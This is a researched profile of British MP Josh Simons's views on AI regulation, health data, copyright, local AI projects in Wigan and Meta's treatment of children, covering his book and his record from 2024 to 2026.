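# Josh Simons on AI regulation, public services and technology companies as an MP, 2024 to 2026

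## Josh Simons and the argument of his book

Josh Simons (born 1993) is a British political theorist and Labour politician who was MP for Makerfield, a constituency near Wigan in north-west England, from July 2024 to May 2026. Before entering Parliament, he had published a theory of how a democracy should govern machine learning, in which computers find patterns in past data and use them to predict or rank new cases. He developed the theory in his Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for the People* (2021), and then in a book of the same name (2023). He was also a minister from September 2025 to February 2026, and by the end was responsible for digital ID, the government's planned digital credential for proving identity.

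### From Harvard to ministerial office

While he was writing about Facebook, Simons also worked there, as a visiting research scientist in the Responsible AI team from 2018 to 2022. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, says he helped set up processes for building machine learning systems responsibly at the company, which is now Meta. He has since said that he warned its leaders about risks to children. In 2022 he became director of Labour Together. In *A message from Josh*, on his website as an MP, he calls it "a think tank that helped get Labour back into power". He ran it until Labour selected him for Makerfield a few weeks before the 2024 general election.

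Once Simons became an MP, how freely he could give his own views depended on his post. Backbenchers speak for themselves, though the party whips expect their votes. A parliamentary private secretary (PPS), an MP who serves as an unpaid aide to a minister, has to vote with the government and by convention avoids speaking about the business of the minister's department. Ministers are bound by collective responsibility, so they defend government policy in public even if they disagree with it in private.

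| Dates | Office | What he was free to say |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Backbench MP | His own view on any subject |
| November 2024 to September 2025 | PPS at the environment department, later at the Ministry of Justice | His own view on technology, short of voting against the government or speaking on his department's business |
| 7 September 2025 to 28 February 2026 | Parliamentary Secretary, Cabinet Office | Government policy |
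| 9 January to 28 February 2026 | Also Parliamentary Under-Secretary, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government policy, including on digital ID |
| 28 February to 18 May 2026 | Backbench MP | His own view again |

The government's biography page, *Josh Simons MP*, gives the dates of his two ministerial posts. His time as a parliamentary private secretary restricted him less than it might have, because neither department ran technology policy, although predictive tools in courts and prisons would have fallen within the justice brief.

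Simons resigned as a minister after reports that Labour Together, under his direction, had hired a firm to investigate journalists who had written about its donations. He had also been accused of falsely linking the journalists to pro-Russian propaganda. He said the affair had become a distraction. The prime minister's independent adviser had found "no basis" for advising that he had breached the Ministerial Code, but saw a risk to the government's reputation. Simons left Parliament in May so that Andy Burnham, who became prime minister two months later, could stand for the seat.

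### Why prediction is political

The book starts from the claim that "prediction is political", as Simons puts it in the abstract. Somebody has to choose which outcome a system predicts, which data it learns from and what happens to people with each score, and each choice favours some interests over others.

*A More Equal Future* (Simons and Frankel, 2022), a Harvard paper that draws on the book but came out before it, gives an invented example. A social network trains a model to predict which job advertisements each user will click on. Women on the network have tended to click on short-term service and office jobs, and men on longer-term manual jobs, which pay more. The model therefore shows women the lower-paid jobs. Women click on the advertisements they see, and those clicks become new training data, which entrenches the pay gap. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because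 it follows from the decision to predict clicks and to learn from a society in which men and women already do different work.

Simons finds it insufficient to make the model formally fair by hiding gender from it, because other facts in a user's profile track gender closely enough to stand in for it. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that US discrimination law rests on two ideas that can conflict. Anti-classification is the idea that a decision-maker must not use a person's race or gender, because it is morally irrelevant. Under anti-subordination, the law exists to stop decisions from entrenching one group's power over another. A shop sign that bars black customers violates both. The two ideas conflict in the advertising example, where the designers discover that the best way to narrow the gap is to give the model each user's gender, but their lawyers tell them that the law forbids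 it.

This conflict rarely surfaced when people made the decisions, because nobody could see what part gender had played in a manager's thinking, whereas a model's inputs can be inspected. The example assumes that using gender works best, and how often that is true of real systems is an empirical question. But it only has to be true of some systems to show that formally equal treatment can preserve an inequality.

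### What political equality asks of a public body

Simons replaces non-discrimination with political equality, the principle that citizens should have equal standing in governing their common life. On this view, an inequality matters when it damages people's capacity to take part in public life as equals. Simons and Frankel contrast a refusal to sell wedding cakes to gay couples, which they think is wrong but not an obvious threat to political equality, with discrimination in access to housing or jobs, which can depress turnout and leave whole groups without a voice in local decisions. Institutions, whether public or private, in principle have heavier duties the more closely they affect people's basic interests, such as security, health and education. Categories other than race and gender also count. The paper calls geography "a neglected category of disadvantage" because people born in poor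 districts face a series of connected barriers.

Under what the paper calls positive equality duties, a public body would have to do three things before using a predictive tool (a system that scores people or cases to guide a decision). It would have to estimate the tool's effects on different groups, compare alternative designs, and take reasonable steps to address any disparities it found. It would then have to keep recording and justifying any that remained. It could use protected characteristics such as race or sex in the tool only to help the disadvantaged group, and only with strong evidence that this would reduce inequality.

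The duties do not include a threshold that officials could use to judge whether a disparity is too large. Simons thinks citizens should keep arguing about which inequalities threaten political equality. He writes that "political equality is political all the way down", a line the philosopher Lily Hu quotes in her review for Boston Review (2024).

### The child-welfare case

One of the book's main cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the office for children and families uses a predictive tool to screen reports of possible child abuse. Simons takes the case from the work of the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. As Hu describes the process, a call screener enters the details of a report into the case system and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool returns a score. The case becomes a "mandatory screen-in" if the score is above one threshold, and is screened out by default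 if it is below another. Staff can override the score, but the office documents and reviews their overrides.

Several of the choices in this system are political in Simons's sense. No file records future harm to a child, so the designers must pick some recorded event to stand for it, and those records reflect the habits of the people who made them. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer children in danger but send investigators to more families who have done nothing wrong. The rule on overrides also shifts authority, because screeners who must explain each departure from the score have a reason to follow it. Leaving race out of the inputs would not settle any of these choices. The positive equality duties would require the office to set out such choices in advance, test them against alternatives and answer for the results. The duties would be most demanding here, because both a child's safety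 and a family's freedom from arbitrary intervention are at stake.

Simons adds a thought experiment in which the tool displaces a caseworker who has empathy, knows the local context and has studied the history of racism in American welfare. Hu calls the book "excellent" and its treatment of these questions among the most clarifying to date, but she objects here that real caseworkers have bad days and biases. She cites the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who holds that the child-welfare system was inflicting "benevolent terror" on poor families long before it had software. Hu argues that if Simons had imagined a caseworker as Roberts sees them, he might have seen benefits in limiting that person's discretion. She concludes that machine learning reveals how much was always at stake in these decisions rather than raising the stakes, and that the public is choosing among human and machine systems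 together, whereas Simons presents a choice among models.

The objection is right. As Hu acknowledges, Simons says elsewhere in the book that under democratic control such tools could "empower experienced staff and promote social equality", but he leaves that possibility out of the Allegheny discussion. His theory still holds up reasonably well after the correction, because political equality does not favour the human caseworker and applies the same tests to the old procedure as to the new one.

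### The proposed act and agency

Simons proposes to put the duties into law through an AI Equality Act and an AI Platforms Agency, which Arif (2023), in *Book Review*, locates on pages 103 and 185 of the book. According to Hu, the act would place positive equality duties on all institutions that use predictive tools. These institutions would have to show reasonable efforts to ensure that their systems do not compound social inequalities and, in some contexts, that they reduce them.

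"AI Platform Agency", by Simons and Frankel, is more specific about powers. Organisations would complete an equality impact assessment before deploying a model, and the agency could request the assessment and access to the data behind it. It could also offer tax breaks or threaten substantial fines. Large firms such as mortgage lenders, Facebook and Google might have to assess every major system and submit reports periodically, while a small start-up might do one evaluation a year and keep it on file. The paper leaves open whether a new agency should do this or existing regulators should get new powers. Either way, scrutiny would shift from courts, which examine decisions after the harm, to designers, who would have to assess their systems beforehand under a regulator's supervision.

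The paper addresses American law, but Britain's Equality Act 2010 already requires public bodies to have "due regard" to advancing equality of opportunity. Simons and Frankel name that act as a possible model, though they would extend it significantly, including to private companies in defined sectors. Much of what Simons wanted for public bodies was therefore already British law, in weaker form, before he became an MP.

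### Facebook and Google as democratic utilities

The second half of the book turns to ranking systems, the software that determines what users of a search engine or social network see, and in what order. Simons had set out the core of this argument three years earlier. *Utilities for Democracy* (Simons and Ghosh, 2020) describes how Facebook combined the predictions of hundreds of models to sort the posts it could show each user, and cites a study in which 95% of search traffic went to the first page of results and a third to the first link. Whoever sets the order therefore shapes what citizens know and argue about. Ghosh had been a policy adviser at Facebook, and the paper discloses that Simons was a paid consultant to the company at the time.

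They object to a company having unilateral control over ranking. People disagree deeply about what counts as hate speech or misinformation, and a private company can impose its own answer on all of them. They argue that a democracy should not leave this power unaccountable, even if the company uses it well.

Simons and Ghosh base their remedy on the American idea of the public utility. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the US Supreme Court let the state regulate what grain warehouses charged, because such businesses were "affected with a public interest". Lawyers and economists of the early twentieth century applied the idea widely, and did not think a company had to be a natural monopoly to qualify. Simons and Ghosh therefore don't need to show that Facebook and Google are natural monopolies, a hard economic question on which they take no firm position. They treat competition law as a complement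 to utility regulation, suited to protecting competition but too narrow for questions about public debate.

The paper proposes four obligations:

- respect for public values such as equal access, non-discrimination and privacy;
- explanations of ranking for citizens, with technical detail and training data for regulators;
- a firewall between the advertising business and the governance of public debate, like the one newspapers keep between advertising and editorial;
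- experiments in democratic governance, among them citizen juries on the design of content-moderation systems and monthly "mini-publics", at which citizens would deliberate on an agenda agreed between regulators and executives.

The authors consider the last of these the most critical. Hardly anyone agrees on what a news feed is for, whereas almost everyone agrees on what a railway is for, so a regulator enforcing rules is not enough. Reviewers disagree about whether the book proposes regulation by the state. Klikauer, in *Review of Josh Simons' Book "Algorithms for the People"*, presents the plan that way. Hu reports that Simons thinks control by state-appointed regulators would itself threaten political equality, and that he wants "democratic utilities" which citizens help to design. The 2020 paper supports Hu's account, as it says that such companies "must be democratically governed" as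 well as regulated.

Klikauer likes the utility proposal but doubts the liberal belief he sees behind it, that if one regulates corporations "all will be fine". Simons himself argues in the book that ordinary regulation would fall short. He writes that his plan "will require reforming the administrative state", and he wants citizens to take part in the companies' decisions. This is a better answer to the charge that he is complacent than to the charge that he is too optimistic. Hu notes that he says only in passing that democracy must come before capitalism, and she doubts that firewalls and citizens' assemblies are enough to achieve this. Simons does not explain how a government would overcome resistance from companies of this size to set up the juries or mini-publics.

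Arif also complains, more mildly, that the title suggests a general study of AI and democratic values, while the book is mostly about Facebook and Google. According to the abstract, the book is about how democracies should govern technology and is not a survey of technology's impact on democracy, which partly answers the complaint. Stone compares the book with Mathias Risse's broader *Political Theory of the Digital Age* and considers Simons's narrower scope a strength, because it ties the philosophy to how the technology works in law and economics.

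### Three questions for his later statements

The framework can be applied in plain terms to a speech in a debate or a written ministerial answer, even though these will rarely mention political equality by name.

1. Do citizens or their representatives set the purposes? Simons's theory asks for public argument about what a system is for, and for a continuing say in how it works. Consulting the public on a purpose that officials have already fixed would fall short.
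2. Is equality protected? A promise not to discriminate meets only the formal standard he rejects. His own standard asks who loses standing as a citizen if the system works badly for them, and what its designers did about that beforehand.
3. Is corporate power made answerable? Strong words about a technology company count for little here unless some public body gains the power to make the company explain or change what it does.

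## His Commons speeches before he became a minister

Simons set out his views on data and AI most fully in the Commons on 12 February 2025, in the second-reading debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. He was then a parliamentary private secretary at the environment department. He argued that the state holds useful data but uses them poorly, a point he had already raised in short questions to ministers.

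### Questions to ministers in 2024

On 25 July 2024, three weeks after his election, Simons asked what the government was doing to get departments to use digital technology. He said that when he worked in AI he had found the barriers "specific, granular and often not glamorous", and gave data sharing as an example. (Beyond the Vote's index, *Speeches by Simons*, lists the question under 24 July because it dates his summer speeches a day early.) On 29 October, the day before Labour's first Budget, he said that the capital Britain had to invest in was "not just physical but digital", and blamed Conservative cuts to technology spending for weak productivity.

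He also sat on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee from 21 October to 9 December 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Josh Simons*. On 3 December he questioned the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, about the national data library, a planned service for opening up public datasets. According to Beyond the Vote's record of the exchange, he asked whether the data were "purely for research purposes" or whether the government might one day use them to deliver services. He also asked how the committee should measure the progress of the new "digital centre of Government".

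### Data as a judgment about risk

Simons began the February speech by defining "data". He said the word has its roots in the word for "fact", but in machine learning it means "the information we choose to record about our world". The etymology is inaccurate, since *data* is Latin for "things given", but the error doesn't affect his argument that people choose what to record. States first counted their people to raise armies, and companies now record driving, sleep and clicks. What anyone collects depends on what they want it for, and Simons argued that this requires constant judgments about which risks to take. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* has the full text.

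Up to this point Simons was restating his book, which argues that choices about data favour some people's interests over others'. He then went beyond it, arguing that these choices also reveal a country's appetite for risk and that Britain had lost too much of its own. He said Parliament kept creating regulators and "tsars" with wide discretion, which prevented a thousand small failures but also prevented larger successes. He wanted MPs to be clear about where they welcomed risk and to take responsibility when things went wrong.

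This is easier to reconcile with his earlier proposal for a new AI regulator than it first appears. He objected to regulators deciding questions that politicians had avoided, and in his book he also worries about leaving public debate to state-appointed officials. His argument is weaker in its use of "we", because he did not ask who bears a risk once the country has decided to take it. A patient with HIV or a psychiatric history has more to lose from a leaked record than a healthy MP does, and his book is about differences of that kind. He also gave no example of a regulator that had been too cautious.

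### Health data and the "privacy lobby"

He used healthcare as his example of where to take more risk. He called for "population-level datasets controlled and owned by the public". The NHS would anonymise the data "through tools such as encryption" and use it to improve services and for academic research. Staff could spot patterns and contact patients early instead of fining them for missed appointments, which he said happened in Wigan. Greater Manchester already had a care record that GPs and hospitals shared, and a platform that combined data from local hospitals. He thought the Bill took first steps in the same direction. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025), a minister had told MPs that morning that the Bill would force different parts of the NHS to start communicating with one another.

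Simons then asked, "whose interests does the privacy lobby serve?" He said think tanks and NGOs often fight in the name of working people to prevent uses of data that working people want. He described an elderly woman at his constituency surgery who had struggled for weeks to see her GP. He said he did not think she would care if her data was in an anonymised database that got her an appointment sooner.

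Simons said there was "a lot of good evidence" that the public are relaxed about such uses, but he cited none. Research on attitudes supports him in part, though "relaxed" is too strong a word because approval depends so much on who wants the data and why. *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), an Ipsos MORI study for the Wellcome Trust, found that people would accept a good deal of data sharing if they could see a public benefit. They grew warier when a company stood to profit, and objected most to insurers and marketers. Public ownership of the data meets only some of that concern, because the NHS buys software from private companies. In 2023 NHS England chose the American company Palantir to supply its main data platform.

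Patients' reactions to two plans to collect GP records are harder for Simons to explain, because they give little sign of a lobby thwarting a public that knew what it wanted. NHS England gave up the first plan, care.data, in 2016 after two years of protest. When the government tried again in 2021, more than a million people in England opted out in a single month, and ministers postponed the plan indefinitely. Those people were a small minority of patients, and campaigners had told many of them how to opt out, so Simons could fairly say that most of the public never objected. But many of the rest had never heard of the scheme. Doctors' organisations had also objected to both plans.

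The strongest reply to Simons is that anonymised records may still be traceable to individuals. If the NHS deletes the names from a set of records, the dates of birth, postcodes and dates of treatment remain, and the combination is often unique to one person. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the governor of Massachusetts in a set of hospital records without names by matching birth date, sex and postcode to the electoral roll. Encryption keeps out people who lack the key, but analysts still have to work on the data, and they may be able to trace whatever they can read.

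The proposal also contains a conflict, because nobody can telephone a patient from an anonymous database. The NHS could find a pattern in anonymised records and let each GP practice apply it to its own named patients, which is probably the best version of what Simons had in mind. The practice would then be using a predictive tool, so the positive equality duties from his book would apply, though he did not mention them.

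None of this requires the NHS to use less data. Ben Goldacre's *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), a review for the health department, recommended secure computer systems in which researchers analyse patient records without taking copies away. These systems would allow most of the research Simons wants at a lower risk, and many privacy campaigners favour them. His more serious critics want to change how health data is used, but he was arguing with people who want to stop its use.

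Political equality is a reason both to use the data and to be wary of using it. A patient who cannot afford a private doctor suffers most when the NHS wastes time. Leaving the data unused also harms people, and privacy campaigners do not always count them. But his standard also requires asking who loses if the system works badly, and the woman at his surgery was an easy case. Public control of data has not always protected patients. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, NHS Digital, the public body that ran the health service's data systems, gave the Home Office patients' addresses to help it trace suspected immigration offenders. The government cut this back in 2018 after MPs protested that it would frighten people away from treatment.

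Simons also welcomed the Bill's changes to what he called the EU's "sprawling GDPR framework", the data protection law that Britain had kept after Brexit, provided that the EU still recognised British law as adequate. The old law barred most significant decisions made by a computer without human involvement. Clause 80 of the Bill allowed many more of them, as long as people could contest the result and ask for a human to intervene, and kept tighter limits on decisions that relied on sensitive data such as health records. Other MPs later proposed amendments to the clause. Simons did not mention it, which is surprising because his book is about such decisions.

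### Social media, the "rare exception"

He gave social media as his example of where to take less risk. He called it "a rare exception to my general view" because it affects citizens' minds and the strength of democracy. He said companies collect data on "unthinking scrolling" to build algorithms that bring in advertising revenue and contribute little to growth, national security or human welfare. He also said citizens were talking to one another in "spaces designed to drive them apart", and that foreign adversaries were often responsible for polluting what they read there. He had raised the same subject on 21 January, when the Home Secretary made a statement on the murder of three girls in Southport the previous summer. After the murders, false rumours about the killer had spread online and riots had followed. According to Beyond the Vote, he drew on his years at a technology company on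 that occasion too.

He welcomed two parts of the Bill. One concerned age checks, which he called "central to protecting our children". The requirement for them comes from the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes sites keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. The Bill instead set up an official register of companies that verify people's identity or age electronically, with rules for them to meet, so that websites and their users would know which ones to trust. Simons thought the new market in these services would be "vital".

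The other part dealt with researchers, who depend on what platforms choose to show them. Simons welcomed it as a provision "to allow researchers to access online safety data" and hoped the government would deepen it. The provision only allowed ministers to make regulations compelling companies to give this access, so researchers would gain nothing until ministers did so.

Control explains why he treated the two cases so differently better than risk does. He wanted more freedom for data "controlled by those accountable to the public", and less for companies accountable only to their shareholders. A leak of the nation's health records would be grave, yet he was prepared to risk it. His position is recognisably that of the book, but his remedies are much more limited. Access for researchers would show the public what a ranking system does, but the company would still decide how it works. Simons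 did not mention democratic utilities or citizen juries, though a backbencher has little time to discuss them in a crowded debate.

Three months later, on 7 May 2025, the Conservatives proposed a new clause requiring the government to review whether to raise from 13 to 16 the age at which children can consent to social media companies processing their data. Ministers would then have had to plan for the change unless the review found it unnecessary. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025) lists Simons among the 292 MPs who voted against the clause, while 159 voted for it. His vote is weak evidence of his opinion of the clause, because no Labour MP voted for it and he would have lost his post by doing so.

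### AI and copyright

Simons briefly discussed copyright in his February speech. The government was consulting until 25 February on a plan to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, which had angered writers, musicians and publishers. Simons said "We should be optimistic", and thought the creative industries could be put on "a secure and stable footing" while "AI is unlocked in this country". He hoped the Secretary of State would listen to the MPs who had spoken for artists. He did not say whether he supported the opt-out or whether companies should have to disclose which works they had used.

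Disclosure became the main point of dispute. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, had persuaded the Lords to add copyright protections to the Bill, and the two Houses disagreed over them until June. A Conservative MP argued for transparency in the Commons on 7 May, saying that "in order to enforce the law, we have to know who is breaking it", according to Hansard. He said the threat to newspapers was especially urgent because AI services were using live news to answer users' questions. Ministers replied that they would legislate on AI and copyright as a whole after studying the consultation, and offered an economic assessment and a report in the meantime.

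| Date in 2025 | Question before the Commons | Result | Simons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Add new clause 2, making AI companies comply with UK copyright law | Lost, 88 to 286 | Voted no |
| 14 May | Reject Lords amendment 49B, on transparency | Passed, 294 to 168 | Absent |
| 22 May | Reject Lords amendment 49D, on transparency | Passed, 195 to 124 | Did not vote against the government |
| 3 June | Reject Lords amendment 49F, on transparency | Passed, 317 to 185 | Did not vote against the government |
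| 10 June | Reject 49F again and offer progress reports instead | Passed, 303 to 189 | Absent |

New clause 2 is the only one of these on which the division lists show him voting. It would have applied British copyright law to models that companies had trained abroad, so it went further than ministers implied when they asked why anyone needed a clause telling companies to obey the law. TheyWorkForYou marks Simons as absent on 14 May, along with 109 other Labour MPs, and again on 10 June. The prime minister also missed both votes. An absence may mean illness, constituency business or leave from the whips, so these two are not evidence of a quiet protest.

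For the other two votes, Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) and *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) give totals by party but do not name individual MPs. According to Parallel Parliament, Simons had voted in 334 divisions by March 2026 and never against the majority of his party, so each time he either supported the government or did not vote.

He therefore never voted for copyright transparency, although in 2020 he and Dipayan Ghosh had wanted regulators to see the data on which Facebook and Google trained their models. The party whip is enough to explain this. His silence in debate is slightly better evidence of his own view, since he could have said that he hoped for a disclosure rule later, as some other Labour MPs did. The Lords gave way on 11 June. According to the Labour MP Valerie Vaz (2025), the final text required the Secretary of State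 to report within six months on progress with the economic assessment and the report on AI companies' use of copyright works. The Bill became law on 19 June.

### Frontier models and the missing AI bill

Early in the February speech, Simons said he was glad the Bill was "not about killer robots or space-age AI" but about government and the services his constituents used every day. AI had also come up earlier that day, when the chair of the science committee asked why Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for AI to be safe, open and trustworthy. The Secretary of State cited national security.

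There is no known speech or question by Simons on a general AI bill, frontier models (the most capable systems) or catastrophic risk. He did not mention these subjects in his February speech, where they would have fitted most easily, or in the fifteen written questions listed by Parallel Parliament. The closest of those questions was about whether British university funding supports Chinese state surveillance. He may have raised the subjects elsewhere, as Beyond the Vote counts 195 contributions by him in all.

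Until September 2025 Simons was free to discuss frontier AI, so his choice of subjects is some evidence of his priorities. It is weak evidence that he thought the dangers were not real, because an MP for a town near Wigan has good reasons to talk about GP appointments instead, and his book is also about systems that institutions already use. As a minister he spoke on the subjects the government gave him, so his silence in that period is not evidence of his own views. Westminster Brief's *Josh Simons* shows that in February 2026, for example, he was answering questions on rural broadband for an absent colleague.

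He also had no government AI bill to debate. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, but no such law passed while he was an MP. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI regulator, which did not become law either. Britain relied on existing regulators to enforce its general laws on data protection, equality, online safety and copyright. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was the main change to those laws during his term. The AI Security Institute tested frontier models for the government but had no statutory powers over the companies. As of December 2026, Britain appears to have no general AI act.

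### Voters' loss of power

On 2 September 2025, five days before he became a minister, Simons spoke on the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Bill, which would pass powers from Whitehall to mayors and councils. He began by saying that "our politics is not working". Beyond the Vote quotes him as saying that people felt their vote was "less a source of power and a decision about our common future" than their only way of showing how bad things had become.

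These lines are not about technology, but they come closer to the idea of political equality than anything in the data speech. In February Simons had described voters mainly as people who wanted to save time and money, and he had hoped that better services and a healthier online debate would restore their trust in democracy. By September he was describing people who lacked power. He had offered them little power in the data speech. Patients would own the health database in common, through the state, but he proposed no way for them to decide what officials did with it.

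## His articles and press statements on local AI and technology companies

Simons's fullest article on AI as an MP was about his own area. He wrote *How AI could transform Wigan* with David Molyneux, the leader of Wigan Council, and the New Statesman published it in 2025, while Simons was a parliamentary private secretary. The article discusses the AI Growth Zones that the government announced that January and promises a digital hub for "this summer". It appeared between that announcement and mid-August, when the old civic centre reopened as the workspace that was to house the hub.

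### Data centres and tins of beans

Simons and Molyneux describe AI as a tool for getting answers out of large quantities of data, and say that what it is used for is "up to us". Simons's book opens with the same claim. They write that AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up planning permission and electricity connections for data centres, matter to the country but "do not, in themselves, generate good jobs or productivity growth in local areas". Miners had to live near the coal, but the people who use a data centre can work anywhere.

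This was a fairly blunt thing for a government aide to publish about one of the government's main AI policies. Ministers were more hopeful. In September 2025 they forecast more than 5,000 jobs from a zone in north-east England. But such forecasts usually include construction jobs and jobs at businesses that might settle nearby, and a finished data centre needs few staff.

In the article, Simons expects more from existing businesses. Wigan is strong in food manufacturing, which sells huge quantities at low margins. The Heinz factory there makes three million tins of beans a day. He writes that factories like this generate millions of data points daily, which they could use to improve packaging or get products to market faster and more cheaply.

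Simons and Molyneux don't work through an example, so this one is hypothetical. The filling machines might put slightly too many beans in each tin, because the company must avoid selling underweight ones. A model trained on past weights and machine settings could predict when a machine was about to drift, and engineers could then safely reduce the excess. A saving of a tenth of a penny per tin would be worth £3,000 a day to the factory, or about £1.1 million a year. A small firm might spend more on the model than it saved, so the argument fits Heinz better than Uncle Joe's Mint Balls, the local sweet maker that the article also mentions.

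The weakest step in the article's argument is the claim that higher productivity would improve "the wages and work of local people". Heinz's American parent company could keep the £1.1 million as profit, or supermarkets could capture it by negotiating lower prices, and a more efficient production line might need fewer workers. Wages would rise only if the workers had the power to claim a share or the factory expanded and had to compete for staff.

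Simons and Molyneux also want sports clubs to analyse players, tactics and spending by fans. (They disclose that the New Statesman's owner, Mike Danson, owns the Wigan Warriors rugby league club.) More importantly, they want the council to use better data to prevent illness, target financial help and get people back to work. They cite a London scheme that pools data from several boroughs to deal with problems such as mould in homes.

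### What became of Scale Space North

The article said that Scale Space North, an "AI and digital innovation hub", would open that summer with the help of Agilisys, the council's IT supplier. Wigan Council's *Arrival of new IT hub in Wigan Borough welcomed* had announced an Agilisys hub in March 2024, before Simons became an MP. The name Scale Space North seems to come from Scale Space in west London, which Imperial College set up with the investor Blenheim Chalcot, according to Singleton's *Imperial launches new scale up community at White City Campus*. Agilisys is one of Blenheim Chalcot's companies.

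The building opened on 16 August 2025. Capital&Centric's *Wigan's Civic opens its doors as radical glow up completes* (2025), the developer's announcement, describes shared desks, studios and private offices, with Agilisys taking 4,400 square feet. Agilisys moved its headquarters there from London in January 2026. Wigan Council's *'Game changing moment' as national tech firm makes Wigan its new HQ* presents the move as a sign of confidence in the borough. Agilisys employs more than 300 specialists, but the council did not say how many would work in Wigan. Neither announcement mentions Scale Space North, so it is unclear whether the promised hub for start-ups ever opened under that name.

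### Who "us" is

"Up to us" leaves open who decides. In the factories it would be the owners, who control the machines and usually the data. In the council it would be officials and councillors. The article says that "a more data-driven council can be a more community-led council". That may be true, but a council can know a great deal about its residents without giving them a say in how it uses that knowledge. A system that picks out people for financial help or a push back into work is also a predictive tool. Under the book's proposals, the council would have to estimate the system's effects on different groups before using it, a requirement the article does not mention.

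Wigan Council had some safeguards of its own. The Local Government Association's *Wigan Council*, a case study of AI in adult social care, describes technical reviews before the council develops a tool. At the time of the case study, most projects were pilots and the council was still reviewing how it carried out equality impact assessments. Agilisys has since claimed that staff use its AI every day in adult social care and in services for children with special educational needs, so the quality of those assessments now matters more.

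The council also depends heavily on one company, Agilisys. UKAuthority reported that their ten-year contract was to cover all the council's IT requirements. A council that formally owns its data may still struggle to change supplier when one company runs every system that holds it. Simons and Molyneux call such partnerships "vital" and do not discuss the terms.

In slides about its work in Wigan, Agilisys says it is "not looking to replace humans, cut jobs, or automate decision-making" and that it develops tools with social workers. That is a reasonable principle, but it covers the council's staff, not the factory workers the article is meant to help. Job loss is also only one of the risks. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2026) expect AI to break work into smaller pieces and give employers more control over it, and they want trade unions to help manage the change.

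There is still a good case for making these decisions locally. According to a comment from the University of Salford, local institutions are often better placed than Whitehall to steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. But public bodies underestimate the costs of oversight and retraining, and devolution without enough expertise could make this worse, according to the same comment.

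### Criticism of X

Simons was much harsher about the large technology companies. In August 2024, after the riots that followed the Southport murders, he criticised changes to the algorithms of X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in 2022. Musk's ownership illustrated the concern in his book about unaccountable control of ranking systems. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000.

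In October 2024 the Guardian reported that Simons thought Westminster's reliance on X was "totally wrong". MPs could have acted on that without a new law by posting their announcements elsewhere. This would have made politicians and journalists less dependent on X but left its ranking system unchanged for everyone else.

### His account of Meta

Simons described working at Meta in two interviews in late March 2026, when he was a backbencher again. In an Observer article published on 29 March, he said he had repeatedly warned the company's leaders that its technology could addict children. On the BBC podcast Newscast, he said he had left because the company was not following his team's recommendations. City AM's *Social media bosses not serious about safety, says MP* quotes him as saying that Meta's leaders "weren't serious", because engagement and revenue mattered more to them than taking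 responsibility.

He also thought the harm came from what engineers build AI systems to maximise. If they build them to maximise clicks, likes, shares and angry faces, he said, they are "designing AI to addict people". A ranking system of this kind learns from what keeps each user on the site, and a child who cannot stop scrolling provides a lot of that data, so the system can addict the child without anyone intending it. The same logic applies to the job advertisements in his earlier work with Frankel.

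The interviews followed two verdicts against Meta. On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection laws and failed to protect children from sexual predators, as SouthGATV's *Meta/YouTube Liable in Social Media Addiction Case* reports. According to a summary on daily.dev, the award was $375 million. The next day a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by KGM, a 20-year-old woman who said that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million. Amnesty International USA notes that Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

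City AM says that Simons "testified in the case". He appears to have done so in a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers outside court) after receiving a subpoena in 2025. It is unclear whether the jurors heard any of his testimony.

The Los Angeles verdict supports his general charge that the products were harmful and that the companies should have known better. It does not establish what he told Meta's leaders or how they replied, and no published document appears to do so either. His deposition would be the best test of his account if it became public, because he gave it under oath.

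Other former employees have given similar accounts. Natalie Troxel was a researcher at Facebook from 2017 to 2022, roughly when Simons was there. In recorded testimony for a federal trial that began in Oakland, California, in August 2026, she said she had hoped her research would improve the products but grew increasingly frustrated, according to MLex (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the same jury that the company put profit ahead of safety. *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that four states brought the case and that the quoted phrase described Instagram's attitude to users under 13. Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that the company had given his team the resources to deal with the risks it raised. His evidence makes Simons's account more plausible but does not confirm any particular warning.

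Meta does not appear to have publicly answered Simons's claims. Meta and Google rejected the Los Angeles verdict and said they would appeal, and as of December 2026 no appeal ruling on either March verdict appears to be public. According to Fortune (2026), their main scientific defence is that there is no clear proof that their products cause addiction. The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not recognise technology addiction, although brain scans of people with social media disorders show changes like those in gambling addiction. In written evidence to the Commons science committee, Meta (2026) said that safety "remains a top priority" and that it was expanding its accounts for teenagers.

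Whether psychiatrists call heavy use an addiction matters less to Simons's argument than Meta suggests in its defence, because a company can be careless about children's sleep or distress either way. But Simons himself used the word "addict", which goes further than the research has established.

### What he wanted done about the companies

On Newscast, Simons supported banning social media for under-16s and mobile phones in schools. He added that a ban should not let politicians "off the hook" for improving regulation, but City AM gives no details of the regulation he had in mind. Ten months earlier, he had voted with his party against reviewing the age at which children can consent to companies processing their data. His later support for a ban is another reason not to read much into that vote.

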